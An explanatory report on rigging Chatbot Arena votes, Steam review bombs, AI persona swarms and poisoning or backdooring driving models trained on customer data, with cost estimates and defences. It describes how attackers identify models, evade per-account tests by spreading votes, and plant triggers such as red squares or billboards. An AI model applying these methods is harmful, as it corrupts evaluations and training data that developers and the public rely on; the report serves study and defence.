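A model rated 1,300 should beat one rated 1,200 in 64% of their matches. Arena calculates the ratings from the votes by finding the set of ratings that makes all the votes together most probable. If two models had played only each other and one had won 64 of 100 matches, their ratings would be 100 points apart.

Because Arena calculates all the ratings together, a vote can change the rating of a model that wasn't in the match. Suppose two models, Ash and Birch, have played each other 100 times and won 50 each, so they have the same rating. A third model, Cedar, has never played Ash but has beaten Birch 52 times out of 100, which puts it 14 points above both. An attacker who wants to promote Ash adds ten votes for Birch over Cedar. Birch now leads Cedar by 58 wins to 52, which puts it 19 points ahead. Ash also overtakes Cedar, because its even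 record against Birch keeps their ratings equal.

### Thousands of votes or hundreds

An attacker first has to find out which answer came from which model. Asking "Who are you?" often works, but Arena discards votes when an answer gives away the model's name. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead sent the same prompts to 22 models many times and trained simple classifiers on the words in the answers. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers recognised most target models more than 95% of the time.

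The researchers then simulated an attacker who votes only when the target model seems to be in the match. The simulation used about 1.7 million real votes on 129 models and did not affect the live site.

| Change in rank | Votes needed | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

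The last column is much larger because the attacker also has to start conversations in which the target model doesn't appear, and gains nothing from them. If Arena picks two of 129 models at random, a given model appears in only about one match in 65.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that an attacker can also promote a model by voting in matches it isn't in. Their simulated attacker identifies both models in every match, works out how each possible vote would change the gap between the target and the model just above it, and casts the one that helps the target most. With 20,000 rigged votes, this raised the target by about ten places on average, compared with four for an attacker who used only the target's own matches. The target still rose five or six places when it never appeared in a match. Adding 100,000 votes from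 ordinary users reduced the gain by at most one place.

Min and colleagues conclude that hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a model's rank, whereas Huang and colleagues estimate that a large move takes a few thousand. But Huang and colleagues count only votes in matches that seem to include the target, while Min and colleagues count every match the attacker takes part in. Their figure should therefore be compared with the tens of thousands of conversations in the table, which means the indirect method saves even more work than the two vote counts suggest.

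Both simulations assume that the attacker can recognise the models, which is harder when there are more of them. In a more realistic test with 25 models, the classifier identified the right one about 79% of the time, and the gain fell to between three and five places.

Arena also doesn't distribute matches evenly among models. The Decoder reports that Singh and colleagues found Google's and OpenAI's models in over 34% of matches at their peak. At that rate, an attacker who needed 322 votes in matches involving the target model would get them in about 950 conversations instead of 18,000. The reduction might be smaller, because Arena reweights votes to correct for uneven sampling.

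### What the defences cost an attacker

Huang and colleagues express the price of an attack as

cost = (N / m) · c_account + N · c_action + c_detector

N is the number of actions, m is the number each account can perform before the site stops it, and the three c terms are the costs of an account, an action and the classifier. Without any defences, one account is enough and actions are almost free, so nearly all of the cost is the classifier, at about $440.

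Limiting the number of conversations per account adds little to the cost of rigging votes. If the limit were 100, moving a model from fifth place to fourth would take 180 accounts. At the average US price of $0.26 per text-message verification, those accounts would cost about $47.

Refusing to count votes on prompts that have been used before makes the attack much more expensive, because the attacker then has to train a new classifier for every conversation. Huang and colleagues estimate that each classifier costs $2.20, for a total of about $40,000 to gain the same single place and $450,000 to climb from fifth to first. However, the companies with the most to gain could avoid this cost by putting a hidden statistical pattern, called a watermark, into their own models' text, or by logging everything their models write and looking up the answers there.

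Min and colleagues tested three other defences against their own attacks. One suspended anyone who gave the same response 100 times in a row. This removed 80% of the gain for an attacker who abstained in every match without the target model, but an attacker can avoid suspension by voting at random in those matches. Another defence, a statistical check on each user's votes, caught one version of the indirect attack. When the attacker cast about 20% of votes honestly, the detection rate fell to 20% and the attacker lost less than 15% of the gain.

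Their last defence discarded any vote for a model that had less than a 30% chance of winning. The indirect attacks still raised the target model six or seven places. The filter also damages the ranking even without an attack, because weaker models sometimes write the better answer. If a model wins 25% of its matches against a stronger one in honest voting, the filter discards those wins and keeps the losses.

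### What Arena knew and what it changed

Huang and colleagues told the site's operator about the problem in August 2024, and Min and colleagues did so in September. The operator said in Huang and colleagues' paper that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. It already had bot protection, limits on voting rate and a system for detecting malicious users, and it was adding reCAPTCHA and logins. Since then, at least one anonymous Reddit user has claimed to have rigged votes and profited by betting on the result. The operator disputed this, and no public evidence settles the matter.

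Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in September 2025 Arena began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. In January 2026, it applied its filters more consistently across all votes, which barely changed the rankings. There may have been little manipulation, or the filters may have missed it. The changelog also records that since March 2026, only the person who wrote a prompt has been able to vote on the resulting videos. Before then, other members of a Discord chat community could vote too, which would have made it easy for a group to coordinate its votes on one match.

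In May, Arena began counting votes from ordinary one-to-one chats that it had turned into matches. This increases the number of votes an attacker has to outweigh. The new votes had biases, including a preference for the answer on the left, and Arena corrects for these when it calculates the ratings. It can correct for the left-side preference because it knows which answer was on the left, but it has no label that identifies votes from a coordinated group.

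Arena now also publishes a range of plausible ranks for each model, based on the statistical uncertainty in the ratings. A reader who sees that a model in fourth place could be anywhere from second to seventh has less reason to care about a gain of one place, but gamblers still care. *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, a blog post by the bot-detection company Castle, describes a bet on which company will have the top text model at noon Eastern Time on 31 December 2026. As with the bets on Malcolm Todd's song, rigged votes would only have to survive until the deadline. The post also reports that Google's answers to one question tended to open with the same word. Arena reveals the models' names after each vote, so every match gives an attacker more labelled examples of how models write, and visitors can vote as often as they like.

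### From the leaderboard to training

Votes on Arena can influence what companies train and release, though they don't directly change any chatbot's weights. Companies test unreleased models on the site under code names, often in several variants. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a test normally collects at least 1,000 votes, and Arena shares conversation data with the companies to help them improve their models. If 100 of a variant's 1,000 votes were planted wins and it won half of the rest, its win rate would be 55% instead of 50%. Against opponents of equal strength, that would raise its rating by about 35 points, which might decide which variant the company releases.

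Arena also gives researchers some of its prompts, pairings and voting results, which a company could use for preference tuning. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), a service called AutoEvals has ranked models since July using reward models, which predict people's preferences and are based on millions of Arena votes. Any rigged votes among them could affect its rankings long after the attackers stopped voting.

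### Testing one account

An operator looking for coordinated accounts usually starts with a few features, each of which also has innocent explanations.

| Feature | Suspicious pattern | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | 200 accounts vote within ten minutes | A newsletter linked to the page |
| Shared targets | The same accounts rate the same 12 games | They are fans of one studio |
| Device or network | 50 accounts use one internet address | They belong to students in one building |
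| Agreement with the crowd | An account keeps preferring the weaker model | Its owner has unusual taste |

Huang and colleagues' test for Arena uses the last feature. It calculates how probable an account's votes would be if an ordinary user had cast them, then simulates many ordinary users and finds the share whose votes are at least as improbable. If that share is below 1%, the operator flags the account.

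Suppose an account votes in 20 matches, and ordinary users prefer the same model 64% of the time in each match. An ordinary user would pick the less popular model about seven times. If the account picked it 16 times, the test would flag the account, because an ordinary user would have only about a 1 in 13,500 chance of picking it at least that often. But the test can never flag an account with only four votes, because an ordinary user would pick the less popular model all four times in 1.7% of cases, which is too often to count as suspicious. An attacker could therefore evade the test by spreading 20,000 votes over 5,000 accounts, which would cost about $1,300 at the American price.

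Attackers can also avoid detection by voting in line with the published ranking in matches that don't matter to them. Huang and colleagues suggest publishing slightly altered ratings, so that anyone who copies them makes recognisable mistakes. Larger alterations make more attackers detectable but make the ranking less accurate for honest readers.

### Testing groups

It is hard to judge an account from four votes, but 5,000 accounts that keep choosing the same targets may still stand out as a group. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) built a system called SynchroTrap to find such groups on Facebook and Instagram. It counts two actions as a match if they have the same target, such as a page or a photo, and happen at about the same time. For each pair of accounts, it divides the number of matches by the two accounts' total number of actions, counting each matching pair once. If two accounts each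 liked 20 pages and 12 of those likes matched, their similarity is 12 / (20 + 20 − 12), or 43%. The system then groups similar accounts into clusters and reports the large ones.

In one month, SynchroTrap found more than two million malicious accounts in 1,156 large campaigns, and the company's checks indicated that over 99% of the accounts the system flagged were malicious. Hundreds of strangers rarely do the same things at the same times repeatedly, even on a site with a billion users, where odd individuals are common. The 99% figure doesn't measure how many campaigns the system missed.

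Reddit now uses language models for a similar purpose. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* reports that the company revokes close to two million inauthentic votes a day. Social Media Today adds that Reddit examines signals from the moment someone creates an account and requires verification from accounts that appear automated. A rise in the number of revoked votes could mean more manipulation, better detection or more mistakes.

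Group tests rely on the same accounts acting together several times, so they aren't much use against people who coordinate only once to vote against one target.

### A thousand colluders in a million accounts

A test that sounds accurate can still accuse mostly innocent people. Suppose a site has a million accounts and 1,000 of them belong to a coordinated group. A test catches 95% of the group and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

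colluders flagged: 0.95 · 1,000 = 950

honest users flagged: 0.01 · 999,000 = 9,990

Only 950 of the 10,940 flagged accounts, or 8.7%, are guilty. Catching every colluder would raise that share only to 9.1%, so the false alarm rate matters far more here than the detection rate. For nine out of ten accusations to be correct, the operator would have to flag no more than about one honest user in 9,500.

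Combining tests is more practical. If the operator runs a second test with the same error rates on the flagged accounts, about 903 colluders and 100 honest users fail both, so 90% of the accounts still flagged are colluders. This works only if the tests make unrelated mistakes. A class of students trying out Arena together might share a network, vote at the same time and use similar prompts, and so fail every test for the same innocent reason.

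The right cutoff also depends on the penalty. Banning 9,990 honest people would be indefensible. Ignoring their votes instead would remove only 1% of the honest data, but because the test measures agreement with the crowd, the lost votes would come from people with unusual preferences. The ranking would then reflect majority taste even more strongly.

### Review bombs on Steam

Neither type of test handles the crowds behind review bombs on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, well. Steam's customers mark a game as recommended or not, and the shop displays the percentage of positive reviews. In a review bomb, a form of brigading, large numbers of people post negative reviews within a few days, often because of something the developer did outside the game. Most of these reviewers are real customers. Valve, which owns Steam, counts only reviews from people who bought the game there,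 so 3,000 fake reviews of a $20 game would cost $60,000 before any refunds.

Valve announced its current approach in March 2019. A program detects unusual review activity on any game and alerts a team of employees, who read reviews and discussions to find the cause. If they decide that the cause has little to do with whether future buyers would enjoy the game, they mark the period as an "off-topic review bomb" and tell the developer. Steam then leaves all reviews from that period out of the game's score. The reviews stay online, and customers can change a setting to include them in the scores they see.

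An early test came that April, when players learned that *Borderlands 3* would be sold only in a rival shop for its first six months. They posted negative reviews of the older *Borderlands* games on Steam, and Valve excluded those reviews from the games' scores.

With this procedure, Valve doesn't have to identify the group's members, but it also discards everyone else's reviews from the same period. Suppose a game has 10,000 reviews, 90% of them positive. In one week it gets 3,000 negative reviews from a campaign and 50 reviews from other customers. The score drops to 69%. Excluding that week brings it back to 90% but also removes the 50 honest reviews. If the same campaign hit a new game in its first week, when 5,000 other people reviewed it, Valve would have to discard those 5,000 reviews too.

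Valve acknowledged this problem in its announcement, saying that it couldn't read every review. It argued that scores would stay accurate because review bombs are usually short. That argument is good for an old game but weak for a new one. *Hijacking online reviews* also suggests that new products need the most protection. In its simulation, one malicious reviewer did much more damage when products had few or no earlier reviews than when each already had several. The reviewer did more harm by giving the best product the lowest rating and the worst product the highest than by rating many products dishonestly, because later users paid more attention to products that already had a high average.

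Players have also objected to Valve's definition of "off-topic". In 2019 the company decided to count complaints about copy protection and licence terms as off-topic because most customers care less about them. Some customers do care, and copy protection that limits how they can use a game is arguably part of what they are buying. The boundary was especially unclear in May 2024, when Sony announced that players of *Helldivers 2* on Steam would need a PlayStation account, which people in many countries couldn't create. Players posted more than 200,000 negative reviews within days, and Sony dropped the plan. They were pressuring Sony, but also warning buyers that they might lose access to the game.

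A human team can weigh such differences, but an anomaly detector can't. However, Valve takes a share of each sale, so it has a financial interest in the scores its employees adjust. It has at least made the adjustments visible and optional. Since 2025, Steam has calculated separate scores for different languages when a game has enough reviews, which keeps a campaign in one language from dominating the score that other customers see.

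### Personas run by AI

Software can now run accounts that behave much less alike than traditional bots do. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal with little human supervision, vary what they write and adapt to the responses they get. One operator could use thousands of these agents to carry out a Sybil attack in which every fake account has a different persona.

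This mainly threatens tests that look for coordinated groups. SynchroTrap finds accounts that act at the same time, but a swarm can spread its actions over weeks and mix them with unrelated activity. Schroeder and colleagues warn that agents could learn to imitate the statistical patterns of real grassroots campaigns, which also come in sudden bursts. An operator that made its tests more sensitive in response would catch more real campaigners by mistake.

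Even a swarm that varies its behaviour has to favour or attack its target often enough to affect the results, so an operator can still look for an unexplained change in the results for one model or game, as Valve does. The operator would then know that something was wrong, but not which accounts were responsible.

The evidence on how well such accounts survive is mixed. Researchers who secretly tested AI-written arguments on a Reddit debating forum reported that 21 of their first 34 accounts were shadow-banned within two weeks, so other members couldn't see their posts. The other 13 kept posting, and the accounts published about 1,700 comments in all. The researchers weren't trying to run the accounts as a swarm, and a more careful operator might have lost fewer.

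Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to fill the web with text intended for AI training. They cite the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that attract few human readers and seem designed for programs that collect training data. The copying is documented, but that alone doesn't show how much it has changed any model.

For defence, they recommend continuous monitoring for improbable coordination, with public audits, and testing detectors on simulated swarms. They also propose optional labels that warn users about suspicious posts, but note that swarms could abuse these by falsely reporting their opponents. They don't expect any detector to stop every attack, so they aim to make attacks more expensive.

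AI lowers the labour cost of running accounts, but not the price of anything else they need. Arena visitors can vote as often as they like, and the main obstacle to rigging the votes is recognising the models, so 5,000 agents casting only four votes each would be hard to stop. A review bomb by 3,000 agents on Steam would still require buying 3,000 copies of the game.

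## Driving data from customers' cars

A group that wants to influence a driving model can do so only by driving, because drivers can't vote for or against the model as visitors to Arena and customers on Steam can with products. The carmaker decides which seconds of that driving become training data. Tesla is the main example because it trains on recordings from millions of customers' cars.

### Which driving counts

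Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports Musk saying that version 11 had more than 300,000 lines of code, including explicit instructions for roundabouts, and that version 12 replaced nearly all of that code with a network that learns from videos of people driving.

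The clips come only from owners who opt in. Tesla has advertised jobs labelling data directly from the fleet, and Reuters (2026) interviewed nine people who used to do this work. They annotated examples of good and bad driving and passed problems on to engineers. They described clips of crashes, speeding, near misses with children, and drivers taking over at the last second because FSD had failed to recognise a pedestrian. Reuters didn't see the videos.

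FSD was driving in many of these clips, so there was no human action to copy until the driver took over. Members of a coordinated group would therefore have to drive by hand or take over from FSD at an agreed place.

Musk has said that large amounts of mediocre data don't help, but Tesla has published little about how it tells good drivers from mediocre ones. Its instructions to labelers suggest that it sometimes counts unlawful driving as good. InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs* summarises Business Insider's interviews with 17 current and former workers. Some said they had been told to disregard signs banning U-turns and right turns on red, and one thought the aim was to make the car drive like a human.

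Other companies give customers less influence over the model, or none. At comma.ai, customers' driving now reaches the model only through the simulator. Waymo's robotaxi passengers don't drive. In an early experiment, Waymo (2018) trained a model on the equivalent of about 60 days of driving by experts, a dataset customers could not contribute to.

In its evidence for European approval, Tesla reports that its engineering drivers covered more than 793,000 miles with FSD in eight European countries without FSD causing a collision. Tesla also ran more than 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six cities, at features such as traffic lights, roundabouts and crossings, and FSD passed more than 99% of them. These tests could reveal a general fault, but they would reveal a fault at one junction only if a test route included that junction.

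The company also tracks how far cars travel between driver interventions. Former employees told Reuters that this figure rose and fell from one update to the next, with no consistent improvement. A small change caused by a local campaign would be hard to notice among such swings.

### Rolling stops, programmed and learned

FSD has rolled through stop signs for two reasons. The first is that Tesla programmed it to. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* explains that a software update introduced the behaviour for junctions where every road has a stop sign. Consumer Reports' *Tesla Recalls 'Full Self-Driving' Because Vehicles Can Roll Through Stop Signs* adds that drivers could turn it on and that it worked at up to 5.6 mph.

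In January 2022, Tesla filed a recall of 53,822 cars with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2022), then disabled the feature with another update. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022), Musk maintained that there had been no safety issues because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear. The episode isn't evidence that FSD had learned this behaviour from Tesla's customers.

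The second case is much better evidence. In August 2023, Musk livestreamed a drive with version 12, which had no line of code for stopping at stop signs. At one junction the car slowed but crossed the painted line without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said Tesla's data showed that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted.

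Neither of them explained how Tesla did this, but the percentage shows how far it had to depart from ordinary driving. If 0.5% of clips show a full stop, there are 199 other clips for each one that does. To make full stops half of the training examples, Tesla would have to give each full-stop clip 199 times the normal weight or collect many more of them.

In this case 99.5% of drivers shared a habit without coordinating, but the habit did not determine how the car behaved once Tesla had noticed it and had a reason to remove it. The same correction would have greatly favoured a small group that deliberately stopped properly, because Tesla needed their clips.

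Speeding is harder to trace to customers' driving. Labelers told Reuters that FSD regularly exceeded speed limits and that engineers treated this as a low priority. One had seen a car doing 60 mph in a 25 mph zone. FSD could have learned to speed from human drivers, but Tesla also sells the behaviour as an option, with a more aggressive mode called "Mad Max". In Europe, Tesla has asked for permission to exceed the limit when surrounding traffic does. It examined 708 European samples in which FSD was over the detected limit, and in 98% of the high-speed cases the car was no faster than the median vehicle around it. FSD would behave this way whether it had copied human drivers or Tesla had set it to keep up with traffic.

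Traffic violations in general are even weaker evidence of imitation. According to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a federal investigation covering 2.88 million Teslas with FSD began in October 2025 after 58 reports of cars running red lights, entering the wrong lane and similar violations. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asks how well FSD detects signals, signs and lane markings and how it responds to them. Few people deliberately run red lights, so a car that runs one has more likely misread the light than copied someone. A petition described in NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) alleges that Tesla's robotaxis speed near schools, but it doesn't establish a cause either.

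### What an imitator does with a minority

Suppose 20% of drivers roll through a certain stop sign at 5 mph and 80% stop. What a model learns from them depends on how it handles conflicting examples.

Many models minimise squared error, the average of the squared differences between their output and what people did. If the model drives at v mph, its error is

error = 0.2 · (5 − v)² + 0.8 · (0 − v)²

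Stopping gives an error of 5 and rolling at 5 mph gives 20. The lowest error, 4, is at 1 mph, the average speed. The model therefore drives through the junction at 1 mph, a speed that no driver chose.

Another kind of model learns the probability of each action and picks one at random according to those probabilities. If it makes one choice per junction, it rolls through 20% of the time. A third kind always takes the most common action, so it stops.

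| Drivers who roll at 5 mph | Model that averages | Model that samples | Model that takes the most common action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 mph | Rolls 1% of the time | Stops |
| 20% | 1 mph | Rolls 20% of the time | Stops |
| 60% | 3 mph | Rolls 60% of the time | Rolls at 5 mph |
| 99.5% | 4.98 mph | Rolls 99.5% of the time | Rolls at 5 mph |

Taking the most common action gives the best protection against a small group, but a group that gets past 50% completely controls the result. The last row shows why Tesla had to solve its problem by changing the data rather than by choosing a different kind of imitator.

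Averaging can also produce a path worse than any the drivers chose. If half the drivers pass a fallen branch on the left and half on the right, the average path goes straight into it. Even a small error can grow, because it puts the car in a position that the human drivers were never in. Waymo noted that pure imitation works smoothly only when the situation is close to the training examples.

These calculations assume that the model can't tell the two groups of drivers apart. If the 20% roll only at stop signs with a yellow sticker, and nobody else drives past such signs, every example with a sticker shows a car rolling. The minority would have planted a backdoor, because all three models would learn to roll at signs with the sticker and stop at signs without it.

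### A red square in a racing game

In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) tested how little marked data such a backdoor needs. They used a simple racing game in which a model receives a small overhead image of the track and chooses one of five actions: accelerate, brake, turn left, turn right or do nothing. A program that had already learned to play supplied the demonstrations.

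The researchers took 5% of the images in which this player accelerated, or 2.31% of the whole dataset, and added a red square to the corner of each, covering nine of its 9,216 pixels. They didn't change the recorded actions. When the square was present, a model trained on this data accelerated in 96% of cases, compared with 31% for a model without the backdoor. Without the square, the backdoored model played almost normally, with an average score of 839 instead of 841, so an ordinary performance test would have missed the attack.

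The square was so effective because it appeared only with acceleration, which gave the attacker a local share of 100%. Marking more images didn't make the backdoor much stronger. Once the researchers had marked more than about 70% to 80% of the acceleration images, the score began to collapse, probably because the model had started to rely on the square as the signal to accelerate.

The harm depended on timing. Showing the square at 100 random moments lowered the average score only from 833 to 795, since accelerating on a straight track does no damage. Showing it when the model would otherwise almost certainly have done something else, such as turn in a sharp bend, lowered the average to about −4,700.

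This attacker had full access to the dataset and could pick the exact images to mark. Drivers can't edit their clips after recording them, but they control the recorded action, unlike the job applicants, who could change their résumés but not their labels. A group could put a red board beside a road, and its members could accelerate each time they passed it. Other drivers would also pass the board and behave normally, so the group would have to take it down whenever its members weren't there.

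A sticker on the windscreen in front of the camera would be easier to arrange but much less useful. It would appear in all of that driver's clips, whether the car was accelerating, braking or turning, so nothing in the training data would link it to one action.

### Billboards, sensor logs and overtaking cars

Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bait and Switch*, attacked a system by changing the scene rather than the data files. In a driving simulator, they trained a model to recognise the colour of traffic lights in one town. It was more than 99% accurate there but only 66% accurate in a second town, so it needed new training data.

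While the car collected these data, electronic billboards beside some of the lights showed a dog when the light was green, a cat when it was red and a fish when it was yellow. The labels gave the true colours. After training, the attacker changed which animal went with which colour.

| Lights with billboards, out of 37 | Accuracy after the switch |
|---|---|
| 3 | 77% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 9 | 64% |
| 18 | 62% |
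| 37 | 34% |

A model trained without the animal trick scored 98% in the same town, even with the billboards in place. With billboards at all 37 lights, the attacked model did no better than random guessing among three colours. The attack also affected lights that had no billboards during training. When the attacker moved the three billboards to other lights for the test, accuracy was only 85%.

The attacker had to control billboards at several junctions and keep them synchronised with the traffic lights for as long as the car was collecting data. Owning a car doesn't give a customer that control, and someone who had it wouldn't need to be a customer. Patel and colleagues tested a system that recognises traffic lights, but the same attack might work on one that imitates drivers. Honest drivers would brake for red lights while the billboards showed the cat, so their driving data would link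 the cat with stopping.

*BADControl*, by Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, targets a simpler part of the car. Cruise control and lane keeping often rely on formulas with a few adjustable settings, which engineers can choose using logs of commands and the car's responses. The attackers add small errors to those logs so that the engineers choose settings that make the car overreact to a particular rhythm. Someone in a car ahead can then cause a crash by speeding up and slowing down in that rhythm, about 11 seconds per cycle in one example.

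In simulations, the attacker's car accelerating and braking at up to 3 m/s² caused a crash in 33% of trials with one type of controller and 78% with another. Harder acceleration and braking caused a crash every time. The same manoeuvres caused no crashes when the logs were clean. A testing program that searched for dangerous manoeuvres for over 15 hours per controller found one crash with the first type and none with the second, so a carmaker might not discover the weakness before release.

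Burbano and colleagues assume that the attacker has tampered with the data loggers in test cars or corrupted an outside data supplier. Ordinary drivers can choose how hard to brake, but they can't falsify the car's record of what happened next. The researchers' strongest defence is to choose settings that limit the overreaction for every alteration of the logs up to a given size. This prevented crashes in their simulations, but the guarantee doesn't cover larger alterations.

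*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack that comes closest to something drivers could stage. Its trigger is the movement of other vehicles, for example two cars overtaking the victim at the same time, and the victim responds by suddenly turning left. The researchers found that a single overtaking car could also cause the turn, so they added training examples in which one car overtakes and the victim drives on normally.

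Their attacker, who might work for an outside annotation company, can rewrite the recorded actions and the rewards that the system learns from. A group of drivers could instead have two members overtake a third, who swerves. All the data would be genuine, and a system that only imitates drivers needs no rewards. But the manoeuvre would be dangerous, and a reviewer looking for good driving would be unlikely to keep the clip.

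### How many drivers one junction would take

Suppose a group wants Teslas to brake at a junction where nobody has to stop. No carmaker publishes the figures needed to calculate how large the group would have to be, so the estimate below uses assumptions. The 2.88 million Teslas with FSD are about 1% of the vehicles on American roads.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Vehicles passing each day | 5,000 |
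| Teslas with FSD among them | 1% |
| Owners who have opted in | Half |
| Passes with a person driving | Half |
| Length of the campaign | 90 days |
| Passes by each member | 120, or two a day on 60 days |

Ordinary owners then make 50 passes a day, or 4,500 in 90 days, and 1,125 of those could become demonstrations. The members all opt in and drive by hand. They need more than 1,125 passes to make braking the most common action, so ten members are enough. One person could do it alone by driving through the junction 13 times a day. A limit on clips per car would stop that, but Tesla says it doesn't link clips to cars, so a limit would be hard to enforce.

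This calculation assumes that Tesla keeps every pass, so ten drivers would be very unlikely to succeed in practice. If Tesla kept one pass in 1,000 at random, the ten drivers together would contribute about one clip, and so would the ordinary drivers. The group would still have its majority, but a network is unlikely to learn much from one clip. The experiments with chatbot ratings suggest that about 100 examples can be enough to change a model, although a driving model might need many more. Getting 100 clips into the dataset would take 100,000 passes, or about 830 members. The group could be smaller if the cars were more likely to save clips of rare events, such as unexpected braking.

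The estimate also assumes that the model can recognise this particular junction. If it can't distinguish it from 99 others with the same traffic, the group has to outnumber the ordinary drivers at all 100, which takes about 940 members even if Tesla keeps every pass. With 10,000 similar junctions, the group needs about 94,000 members, or 3% of all Teslas with FSD. A landmark that appears nowhere else, such as an unusual statue, would make the group's task much easier.

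### What selection, simulation and rules would remove

Braking for no reason looks like bad driving, so a reviewer or an automatic filter should reject many of the group's clips. If it rejects 90% of them and, by mistake, 10% of the ordinary ones, the group needs nine times as many passes for a majority. With 100 similar junctions, the number of members needed rises from about 940 to 8,400. Members could avoid some rejections by braking gently, as if they had seen someone about to cross, but the model would then learn only to brake gently. Training methods that give less weight to unreliable demonstrators could further raise the number of members needed.

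Simulation adds another obstacle. Ten drivers with 120 half-minute clips each would contribute 600 minutes, or 0.024% of the 2.5 million minutes used to train comma.ai's simulator. Their braking would matter only if the simulator learned to generate it and then produced scenes similar to that junction.

Some companies also add fixed rules to the learned model. Woven by Toyota's *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco* describes a simple layer of rules that can, for example, make the car stop a minimum distance before a red light even if the model would stop closer. A group could hardly teach such a car to stop too close to a red light, however many clips it supplied. But such rules are better at preventing illegal driving than excessive caution. Braking at an empty junction breaks none of them, though it can be dangerous if another car is close behind.

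If the campaign got past all of these obstacles, customers would notice their cars braking for no reason and press the accelerator. Their corrections would have to reach Tesla as clips and then go into a later version of the model, so they would take longer to have an effect than corrections to a traffic map, which work within minutes.

### Owners with an audience

Some Tesla owners have influenced FSD without having to outnumber other drivers. Business Insider interviewed more than a dozen current and former employees, who said that clips from Musk's own cars got meticulous attention and that data from well-known drivers, such as YouTubers, got "VIP" treatment (summarised in Electrek, 2024). As a result, FSD may work better on the routes these people drive. It isn't clear how Tesla identified their clips, given its promise not to link clips to a driver or car.

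Notebookcheck names two of the YouTubers, Tesla Raj and Chuck Cook. A former test driver said he had tested FSD on San Francisco's winding Lombard Street after Tesla Raj posted a video of it failing there. Cook said Tesla's test drivers often came to his neighbourhood.

Former labelers told Reuters that news reports and social media posts often prompted new projects. One began after a video showed sunlight reflecting off a passenger's watch, blinding a camera and shutting FSD down. Ordinary drivers' difficulties can have a similar effect without publicity. According to The Information, Tesla's team noticed problems people were having with FSD in San Francisco's Sunset District. A group could try to attract this kind of attention by repeatedly taking over from FSD at the same junction.

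Before its robotaxi launch in Austin in June 2025, Tesla spent months filming the service area and doubled its Utah labelling office to about 300 people, who worked mainly on the launch. A customer campaign in such an area would have to compete with a large amount of data that Tesla had collected and labelled itself.

None of these owners had to organise other drivers or change how they drove. A single popular video may do more to get a junction fixed than clips from hundreds of drivers. But publicity is a poor way to train the cars to drive badly, because it works by getting Tesla's staff to look at the problem. They would see that the junction was empty and the car had no reason to brake.

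## Learning from demonstrations when some demonstrators collude

A carmaker can't review every clip that its customers' cars upload, so the training method has to cope with bad ones. Researchers have developed several such methods for behaviour cloning, mostly on simulated tasks and robot arms, and have usually tested them on demonstrators who were clumsy or acted at random. A coordinated group is harder to handle because its members all make the same mistake.

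### Keeping the demonstrations that agree

*Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (Hussein, Petrik and colleagues, 2021) gives each demonstration a weight between 0 and 1. The operator states how many demonstrations it can trust, and the weights must add up to that number. The method chooses the weights using entropy, a measure of how unpredictable people's actions are in a given situation. Entropy is zero if everybody brakes and one bit if half brake and half accelerate.

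For any set of weights, the method fits the least predictable (highest-entropy) model that matches the weighted demonstrations, which avoids assumptions the data don't support. It then picks the weights that give this model the lowest entropy. Random demonstrations raise the entropy, so they lose their weight.

In a small grid where an agent had to reach the opposite corner, the method gave three random demonstrations a weight of zero, kept two correct ones and learned behaviour that was 92% accurate. It could identify random demonstrations even when they outnumbered the correct ones. For two standard control tasks, the researchers made bad demonstrations by swapping each of the expert's actions for the opposite one. The method removed these too when they were in the minority, but when they outnumbered the correct ones, the model behaved almost at random.

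Colluders can defeat the method without a majority. Suppose ten drivers pass an empty junction. Three keep their speed, two ease off and one speeds up slightly, while four colluders all brake. The operator correctly sets the number of demonstrations to trust at six. The six honest demonstrations have an entropy of 1.46 bits. A set made up of the four colluders' demonstrations and two from drivers who kept their speed has only 0.92 bits, because the colluders agree with each other more than the honest drivers do. The method therefore keeps every colluder's demonstration and discards four honest ones.

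### Sorting drivers into 21 buckets

*Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) adapts a statistical tool called the median of means, which divides the data into buckets, averages each bucket and takes the median, the middle value when the averages are in order. With 21 buckets, the median is the 11th value. If at most ten buckets are bad, at least 11 are good, so the median can't lie outside the range of the good buckets' averages.

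One method works on single records, each consisting of a situation and an action. It shuffles all the records into buckets and compares how well the current model and a rival model predict the actions in each bucket. It picks the bucket with the median result, uses only that bucket to improve both models, then shuffles again. If α is the share of bad records, each bucket can hold at most 1/(3α) records. When 1% of records are bad, the limit is 33 per bucket, and about 72% of buckets that size contain no bad records.

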